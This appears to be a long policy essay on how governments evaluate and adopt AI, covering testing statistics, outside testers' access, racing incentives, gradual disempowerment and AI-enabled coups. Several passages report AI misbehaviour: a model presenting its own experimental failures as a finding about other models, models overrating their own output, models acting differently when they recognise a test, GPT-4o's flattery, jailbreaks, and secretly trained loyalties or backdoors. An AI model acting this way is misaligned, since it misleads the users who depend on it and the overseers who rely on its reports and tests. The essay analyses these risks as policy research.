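Officials do not always defer to algorithms. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly using an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

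People who distrust AI too much miss out on good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that an AI system read chest X-rays more accurately than about two-thirds of the radiologists in their experiment. Yet showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

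Distrust of computers can also kill people. In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker would. Planners have also made errors like the one at Minab without using AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers using outdated maps had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office.

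People can also make worse routine decisions than an algorithm would. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York bail cases to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. In a simulation, following the algorithm instead of the judges would have cut these failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures. The simulation used past records, and judges may care about things the algorithm did not measure. But the result means that an agency cannot justify leaving a decision to people just because the algorithm makes mistakes.

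A system that makes fewer errors than human officers can still be worse for some claimants, because its errors can be concentrated on one group. Suppose 100 officers each decide 1,000 claims and get 5% of them wrong, for various reasons, making 5,000 errors in total. A claimant who is unlucky with one officer may do better with another. A single system that gets 2% of the same claims wrong makes only 2,000 errors, but they may all concern people with irregular work, as Robodebt's did. Those people will get the same wrong answer every time they apply, unless their appeal goes to someone who does not use the system.

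## Why governments struggle to evaluate the AI they use

An agency that knew which claims its AI system gets wrong could send those claims to a human officer. But few agencies have much of the evaluation capacity needed to find out, meaning the staff, access, methods and computing power to test a system themselves.

A full evaluation would tell the agency how well the system does the work it will be given, how often it fails badly, what an attacker could make it do, and whether all of this will still be true next month. Nobody, including the developer, can evaluate a frontier model this thoroughly. Engineers can follow every calculation inside a model, but they can't yet use these billions of numbers to explain reliably why it gave one answer and not another, so they learn about it mainly by trying it out.

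### Test scores and real work

Most published scores come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with answers that a computer can usually mark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why these scores can mislead. Designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, not to compare models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

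Three staff members at Epoch AI, which publishes a well-known index of benchmark scores, gave models some of the organization's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They marked the results by the standards they apply to human work. In October 2026 the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and a manager who did not know the subject might well have believed it.

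Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. An agency choosing between them by the index could just as easily have picked the one that was worse at this kind of work. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so an agency should not let a model grade its own work.

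A model with a high average score can still produce a lot of unusable work. Suppose a briefing has to meet 20 requirements, and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. The model's average score is 95%, but only 0.95^20, or about 36%, of its briefings meet every requirement. Someone has to find and correct the faults in the rest.

Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch's tasks come from the work of a small research group, and a tax office would get different results. An agency can copy the method with a sample of its own past cases. Fifty cases would show whether a model can do the work at all, but little about rare failures.

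### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent. The chance that n trials produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which such a clean run had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 50 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials in total if one of them fails.

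A national benefits system might use a model 10 million times a year. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would fail 1,000 times a year. To show that it will fail no more than about once a year, the agency would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The hardest part of testing an AI system is usually checking its answers. A computer can run 30,000 short trials in about a day, but an officer who needs ten minutes to check each answer would take 5,000 hours, or about three working years. The agency could use another AI system to check the answers. But if that system misses half of all failures, finding none in 30,000 trials shows only that the true failure rate is below 2 in 10,000, and the agency must run twice as many trials to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Testing takes much less staff time when the right answers are already on file, as they are for old benefit claims that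 officers checked carefully at the time.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs 300 scenarios 100 times each has 30,000 trials. But if the scenario largely determines whether the model fails, the tester has learned about only 300 situations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 1% than to 0.01%. Robodebt's averaging method, for example, could have passed any number of trials on people with steady earnings.

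The formula also assumes that the trials resemble a random sample of real use. An attacker's requests don't, because an attacker searches for a request that works and then repeats it. Testers therefore measure how much effort an attack takes. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the expert time needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That is real progress, but an intelligence agency can easily spend seven hours on an attack.

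### Models that change after the test

A supplier can change a hosted model at any time, and a small change can have large effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had, and the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Results from automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

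An agency can avoid surprises like this by running an open-weight model itself or by getting the supplier to keep the same version available. It then has to choose between an old model it has tested and a better one it hasn't. If a new version comes out every three months and testing takes one month, staff who always switch immediately will spend a third of their time on an untested model. The agency can also invalidate its own tests, for example by rewriting the model's instructions or connecting it to another database.

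Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) finds that bad results are also harder to interpret when a model believes its surroundings are simulated, but advises testers to treat them as important evidence anyway.

### What developers let testers see

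An outside tester usually depends on the developer for the model and for much of the information about it. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

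METR had much better access for its next project, a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI.

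The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, which is a risk for any tester that works by invitation.

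Redaction can also change a reader's impression. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence reflected Anthropic's best guess, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

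METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how employees used the model was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Without an outside reviewer, a government reading either report would have had to rely on the company's own assessment.

Anthropic has a fair reason for withholding some of this from its competitors. It let METR publish the main conclusions and disclose that it had made redactions. But the risk of helping competitors does not justify keeping evidence from a government tester that can keep secrets. Drug regulators routinely see formulas and manufacturing methods that they never publish.

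### The public testers

Four public bodies do most of the official testing of frontier models in the United States and Europe. The staff and budget figures below are from 2024 and 2025 and may have risen since.

| Body | Power over developers | Staff | Budget | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | Voluntary, by agreement with each developer |
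| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None of its own | A small team | $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Voluntary, by agreement with each developer |
| US National Security Agency | Decides which models are "covered" | Secret | Secret | Voluntary, up to 30 days ahead of everyone else |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access, and impose fines | More than 125, including many lawyers and policy officials | €46.5 million to set it up | Limited, since its powers apply mainly to models on sale in the EU |

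The British institute has no legal powers, but it has money and skilled staff. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but its annual budget is less than a tenth of what Abecassis and colleagues project one leading training run will cost in 2026. Developers cooperate with it partly because it finds flaws they want to fix.

The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict models under export law but isn't bound by the centre's findings. The centre can test Chinese open-weight models without permission, and has published several such evaluations, but it needs the developer's consent to test closed models.

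The NSA measures AI models' hacking ability against the classified threshold in Trump's executive order. It has long experience breaking into computers and can use secret information about foreign attackers' methods. But a county welfare office learns nothing from a test whose results it isn't allowed to see. And because the NSA also spies, a country that buys American AI can't assume that the agency will share everything it finds.

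Only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or with its source code, and hire independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But RUSI points out that laboratories are reluctant to open up to the office because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. A developer can also avoid most of these powers by not selling a model in Europe, as happens anyway when it reserves its strongest models for American partners.

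A body without powers over a company may see more, because the company risks less by showing it a problem, but the body loses that access as soon as the company changes its mind. In September 2026 the British institute found that another government could make a company withdraw access.

All four bodies also look mainly for dangers to the public, such as help with hacking or making weapons. They don't usually measure how often a model misreads a payslip or leaves out a fact that matters to an asylum claim. The department that uses the model has to test for such mistakes itself, but seldom has staff as skilled as the institute's.

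### Britain's loss of access

Soon after the government founded the British institute in 2023, leading developers began letting it test models before release. At the beginning of September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to the institute. Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones.

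The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American policy on computer security, and that a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

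That is hard to reconcile with the institute's role in June, when it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the government had not applied it consistently. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

On 22 September, while the request was in force, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Unlike Mythos 5.1, these three models were released to customers, so Britain's official testers could have got them only at about the same time as everyone else.

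On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it behind the scenes, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Reuters had no immediate confirmation from the administration or the two companies (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

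The gap lasted about a month, counting from the first reports about Mythos 5.1, and probably did little long-term harm. But it showed how weak the institute's position is. The White House published no order that Britain could have challenged, and news reports differ on whether it asked the companies or instructed them. Britain regained access through a minister's personal lobbying. A country with less influence in Washington might not have managed it, and Britain has no guarantee of access to the next model.

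### What a country loses without test access

A country that can buy a model but not test it beforehand can still try it on its own files, which is the most useful test for office work. It can also examine open-weight models as thoroughly as it likes and read what other testers publish.

A government that tests a model only after launch loses the chance to have flaws fixed before anyone uses it. If the British institute finds a jailbreak two weeks after launch, criminals have had two weeks to find it too before the developer can strengthen the safeguards.

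The country also sees less of the model than an official tester might. Developers may give official testers a version with weaker safeguards, or let them read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, while a paying customer gets the finished product. If the model refuses nearly every request to attack a network, the customer learns that the safeguards work against ordinary requests, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. A customer that tries hard to find out may lose its account, because automated monitoring can't easily distinguish a government tester from a hacker.

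Advance knowledge of what a new model can do matters most for defence. If the model finds flaws in hospital software far faster than the last one, Britain's cyber security agency should tell hospitals to patch immediately rather than wait for scheduled maintenance. American agencies could pass on a warning, but they test for dangers to American systems first and may know nothing about software that only British hospitals use.

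These losses build up over time. Testers who never see the newest models fall behind, and the best of them can easily find work at an AI lab. The country then has less to offer developers in return for access, and becomes less able to judge whether the assurances it gets from Washington are reliable.

The American position is defensible in itself. Repairing its own systems before others see the model would give the government the same kind of head start that Project Glasswing gave its partners. If the American review took two weeks and the British one followed immediately, still before release, Britain would lose very little. The September request was damaging because it set no public time limit, and companies kept launching models in the meantime.

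### Medicines and aircraft

Governments rely on many things they did not make and do not fully understand. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without knowing how it relieves pain, and scientists still debate the details. A health ministry that buys Airbus helicopters does not check the engineers' calculations. On this view, officials need good reason to trust the people who check a language model, but they don't need to understand the model themselves.

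This reply is right that full understanding is too high a standard and that regulators accept products on limited evidence. International guidelines generally expect about 1,500 people to have taken a new medicine for long-term use before regulators approve it. By the 3/n rule, if none of the 1,500 suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect 1 patient in 500. An AI system can go through far more trials than that, at much lower cost and with no risk to patients.

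But the trust depends on more than the trials themselves, starting with a legal duty to produce evidence. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better proof of its safety, and the company could not sell it while she waited. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, very few of them American. No public body that tests AI models in the United States or Britain can block a release for lack of evidence. The EU AI Office has some comparable powers, but developers do not need its approval to launch a model.

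A medicine also stays the same after approval. The manufacturer needs permission for significant changes to the formula, and every tablet in a batch should have the same effect as the ones in the trial. An open-weight model on an agency's own servers is just as stable, but a hosted model is only if the supplier promises not to change the version.

Regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses, whereas companies sell one AI model for almost any kind of office work. Good results in summarising letters are weak evidence that a model detects fraud well. An agency can follow the medical practice by approving a model for one task at a time, based on evidence from that task.

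Aviation relies less on trials because its safety target is too strict for them to verify. Regulators require that a failure that would destroy an airliner be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this point about flight software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Engineers instead analyse how each part can fail and give critical systems independent backups.

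Neither method transfers well to language models. Nobody can yet list the ways a model's billions of numbers might produce a disastrous answer. Backups help only if they fail separately. If two models each err in 1 case in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model is therefore a much weaker safeguard than a second hydraulic system. Where the task allows it, an ordinary program that checks the model's arithmetic against fixed rules may be a better backup.

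Both industries also learn from failures. Doctors report suspected side effects, and independent investigators publish their findings on air crashes even when these embarrass a manufacturer. The AI industry is only starting to do this. According to The Straits Times, Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but this doesn't cover other failures, such as a wrongly refused pension.

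Trusted systems can fail badly when the manufacturer controls the information. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the American regulator about that software. Regulators elsewhere had largely accepted the American approval of the aircraft. China grounded the planes the day after the second crash, and European regulators did so a day later, both before the United States. The European regulator then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

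The aviation regulator could ground the aircraft because it had its own engineers and a legal right to the evidence. Airlines could also keep most of their flights going with other aircraft, though at considerable cost. A government that wanted to suspend a faulty AI model would need the same expertise and access to evidence, plus enough staff or a second system to carry on the work while it investigated.

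## Whether competition makes governments adopt AI too early

A government that tests an AI system before adopting it may fall behind rivals whose armed forces adopt the technology first. Airlines didn't face this risk when regulators grounded the 737 MAX, because their competitors couldn't fly it either. Careful testing takes months, so each state adopts AI systems before it can evaluate them. By the time serious faults appear in a system, the state has organised its work around it and can't easily withdraw it.

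Several writers make parts of the argument that competition leads governments to adopt AI too early. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development and regulation to lose ground to countries that give more power to AI, which creates a strong incentive to adopt it early. In Clancy and Naugle's model, an arms race may begin once leaders focus on how their AI compares with an adversary's. Patell and Guest suggest that governments afraid of American dominance might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up. But these writers reason from incentives, and well-documented cases of a government adopting AI too early because of a rival are hard to find.

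### How much rivalry explains

Rival states do adopt AI, but they have reasons besides competition. British civil servants wanted to keep Copilot because it saved them time, and American agencies could get ChatGPT for a dollar. Some government offices, such as tax offices, have no foreign competitor. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list cheaper administration and tighter control over officials as separate reasons. Rivalry matters most to armies, intelligence agencies and the people who defend computer networks.

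How much a state loses by waiting to adopt a new model depends on the task. Suppose a new model comes out every three months, and a careful army tests each one for a month before switching, while its rival switches immediately. The careful army then uses an older model than its rival for one month in three. That month could matter a great deal in hacking, but very little in ordering spare parts. The careful army also learns from its rival's mistakes.

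Evaluating an AI system takes time, since ruling out even fairly rare failures takes tens of thousands of checked trials. But a government can use a system while testing it. A benefits agency could let a model process claims alongside its officers for six months and compare the results. It would pay for both, but the officers could still do the work if the model failed. The danger comes from dismissing them before the comparison is finished.

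Withdrawing an AI system is difficult mainly when an organisation has built it deeply into its work. The US Treasury removed Claude within a week, while the Pentagon took about seven months. The argument that competition makes governments adopt AI too early is therefore more convincing for military and intelligence systems, where rivalry is intense and replacement is slow, than for government as a whole.

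### When an unreliable weapon is a disadvantage

Just Security points out that complex AI can behave unpredictably and that opponents can hack or manipulate it. If so, an army that fields AI before it is reliable helps its enemy, and competition should reward the state that tests most carefully.

The United States discovered only in the Second World War that its submarines' Mark 14 torpedo was defective. The Navy had hardly ever fired it with a live warhead, partly because each torpedo cost about $10,000. It ran too deep, its magnetic exploder often failed, and its contact exploder could fail on a direct hit. Crews complained almost at once, but the bureau responsible for the torpedo blamed them, and the Navy did not fix the last fault until autumn 1943. The faults were a serious disadvantage, but haste did not cause them, because the Navy had had years to test the torpedo.

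The Soviet submarine K-19 is a better example of rivalry causing haste. The Soviet Union built it in a hurry to match American missile submarines. In July 1961 one of its reactors lost its coolant and had no backup cooling system. The crew improvised one, and eight men died of radiation sickness within weeks.

Competition rewards testing only if failures quickly become obvious to the people who chose the system. Hackers find out within days whether a tool works. A targeting system may perform well in exercises for years before a war exposes its faults, and a benefits system can wrong thousands of people without weakening the state. American policy in 2026 gives some evidence that governments may still make time for testing under competition, since Trump's order allowed up to 30 days of government testing before release, even though the American lead was only a few months.

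### The outage at the National Security Agency

On 17 November 2026 the NSA's internal network for classified information went offline during what the agency called "scheduled routine maintenance" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Several reports linked the outage to hurried repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said repairs to PHP, a programming language used for websites around the world, had caused some systems to "not come back up". Several other sources gave CBS News the same explanation (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

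AI helped make those repairs urgent. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a security audit found one of two serious PHP flaws in 2024. PHP's small developer team feared that fixing it would break other software, and work on the repair stalled repeatedly. In August 2026, a review by AI companies drew serious attention to both flaws. When the PHP Foundation publicly explained the flaws on 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

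Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, describes reports that tie several of the month's outages to repairs of flaws that AI had found. But the NSA's network failed almost four weeks after the October warning, so the fix was not obviously rushed. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, adds that nobody had established whether AI or a person found the flaw. His source said classified national security work continued unimpeded. The agency was mostly back to normal by 20 November, he reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, and officials have found no link between its outage and the month's others.

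The NSA was also repairing ordinary software, not adopting AI, so the outage is weak evidence about rivalry between states. But it does illustrate a related pressure to install security repairs quickly. Google reported in November that attackers were using language models to examine repairs and find the flaws they fix. If an agency tests a repair for a week before installing it, attackers have that week to find the flaw. As attackers get faster, the agency can safely spend less time testing.

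### The racing model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how far competitors would cut safety to win a race. In their model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

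A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

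se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more and skimping on safety helps less. Enmity makes the race more dangerous by raising the value of winning. Adding teams also makes it more dangerous, because each team is then less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness.

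Armstrong and colleagues also solved two versions in which teams know more. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when capabilities are unknown. When capabilities are public, the leader sees how close the second team is and cuts its own safety just enough that the second team would gain nothing by cutting further. The leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by e. If e = 1 and the two best teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. If the gap were 1 or more, it would take every precaution.

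These results have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, the danger can be lower if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.25, the danger is 42% if they know everyone's and 73% if they know only their own. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can also reduce the danger. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

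The racing model is compatible with the stag hunt, in which inspections make restraint easier, because those inspections show whether a rival is holding back, while the information in the racing model shows how capable the rival is. A real inspection would probably reveal both, so it could reassure a state about its rival's conduct but alarm it about how close the rival is in capability.

### What drives the model's results

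The model assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything. That could describe a contest for lasting dominance, if AI can provide it, but not the adoption of office software, which has no end point. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If losing teams' systems could also escape or fail badly, the danger would be higher than the formulas predict. Finally, the model assumes that no regulator can stop a team, although the US government briefly stopped Fable 5.

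The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Suppose a team recovers half the lost speed because its precautions also make the system work better. Its score becomes c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with e = 1 and an original μ of 1, the danger falls from 50% to zero if they know neither team's capability, and from 67% to 42% if they know both. The objection about unreliable weapons therefore greatly changes the result, as long as teams discover in time that careful testing improves performance.

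### Secrecy and outside testing

The racing model offers some support for withholding. When capabilities are publicly known, a leader chooses more safety the further it is ahead of its nearest rival, so a state that secures its lead has time to test. But the model assumes that a leader always uses a larger lead to be safer, and it leaves out outsiders who find faults.

Outsiders can find faults quickly. Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak within days of Fable 5's release, even though the model had been tested beforehand. Secrecy also contributed to the Mark 14 torpedo's problems. The Navy guarded its magnetic exploder so closely that most submarine crews had no experience with it before the war.

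Openness alone does not ensure that flaws are fixed quickly. Anyone can read PHP's code, but after auditors drew attention to a flaw in 2024, the developers took two years to settle on a repair. A state with a secure lead might use that time better, especially if it employed more engineers to make repairs. It could also bring in many outside testers under confidentiality rules, which would provide much of the benefit of openness without releasing the model. In September the White House instead asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

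Researchers could help settle whether withholding improves evaluation by counting the serious faults outsiders find in the month after a restricted model becomes public, then comparing that with the count for a similar model that had no restricted period. If outsiders find just as many, the restricted testing achieved little. The researchers would have to adjust for the number of users, since a popular model has more people looking for faults.

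They would also need to know how long developers tested each model and how far ahead they thought they were at the time. If testing times shrink whenever a rival gets close, a secure lead probably does improve safety. If testing times stay the same, developers are using their leads for something else. Companies and governments have most of these figures but publish few of them.

### States that need their people less

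Over a longer period, competition could weaken a government's reasons to serve its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can use that money to keep elites and the army loyal.

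If AI did most of the work, governments could live on taxes on its profits, as some now live on oil revenue, and depend less on their citizens. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice that voters could not understand. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, because people lose influence without a sudden takeover. A state that resisted these changes for its citizens' sake might fall behind its rivals.

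By one measure this is still far off, since individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. Votes also seem able to protect people whose work the state does not need. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, and Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. But pensioners live alongside workers on whom the state depends, and no democracy has yet had to protect a population made up almost entirely of people whose work it does not need.

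Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it, which might slow, redirect or reverse AI adoption. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they spread. Both could be right at different times, because resistance is more likely to work while the state still needs workers and police officers.

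### Seizing power with AI

A small group might not wait for such a gradual change. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let people seize power without the cooperation of many others, which has traditionally been necessary. In August 1991, for example, an attempted coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, which an army of obedient AI systems might have been willing to do.

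Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to him personally. A developer could secretly train models to stay loyal to it after the government buys them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Withholding advanced AI makes the third danger worse if it leaves the strongest models with a handful of officials or executives.

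The scenario requires AI that can do far more of the work of armies and governments than it does now. Sole access would be hard to keep while several companies have models of similar strength, though a well-prepared group might need it only briefly. The plotters would also have to trust the AI. If they used it to replace everyone who could have stopped them, few people would be left to stop the AI if its aims turned out to differ from theirs.

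Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. Hubinger and colleagues' experiments with hidden backdoors suggest that secret loyalties will be difficult to detect. A government could let its legislature, courts and independent testers use a model without sharing it with foreign states, although each of them would add some risk of a leak.
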